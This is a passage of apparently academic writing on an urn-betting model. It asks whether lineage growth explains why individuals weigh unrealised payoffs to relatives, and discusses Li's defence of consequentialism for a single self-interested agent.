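The lineage that grows faster bets on black when yellow brings nothing and on red when yellow brings three offspring, as the urn agent planned. After 100 generations split equally between the two urns, the lineage that bets on red when yellow brings three offspring is about 2.2 times as large as the one that bets on black. Yet an individual that hears "not yellow" has an even chance of having drawn black or red, so it would be indifferent if it cared only about its own expected number of offspring. The yellow payoff matters because the individual's relatives receive it, and a bet on red does well in the generations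 when few of them draw yellow.

Li points out that consequentialism fails here because individual welfare and population growth are different goals. A single agent that cares only about its own payoff has no relatives in the yellow branch, so Li keeps consequentialism for that agent. The model could explain why creatures might evolve to count unrealised payoffs, but it gives no reason for an individual to share the population's goal.

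The result also depends on each individual drawing separately. If one ball decided the payoff for a whole generation, and every colour left some offspring, long-run growth would depend on the average logarithm of the payoff across generations, which is an ordinary expected utility. The payoff from yellow would then not affect which bet is better when the ball is not yellow, because nobody in those generations would have drawn yellow.
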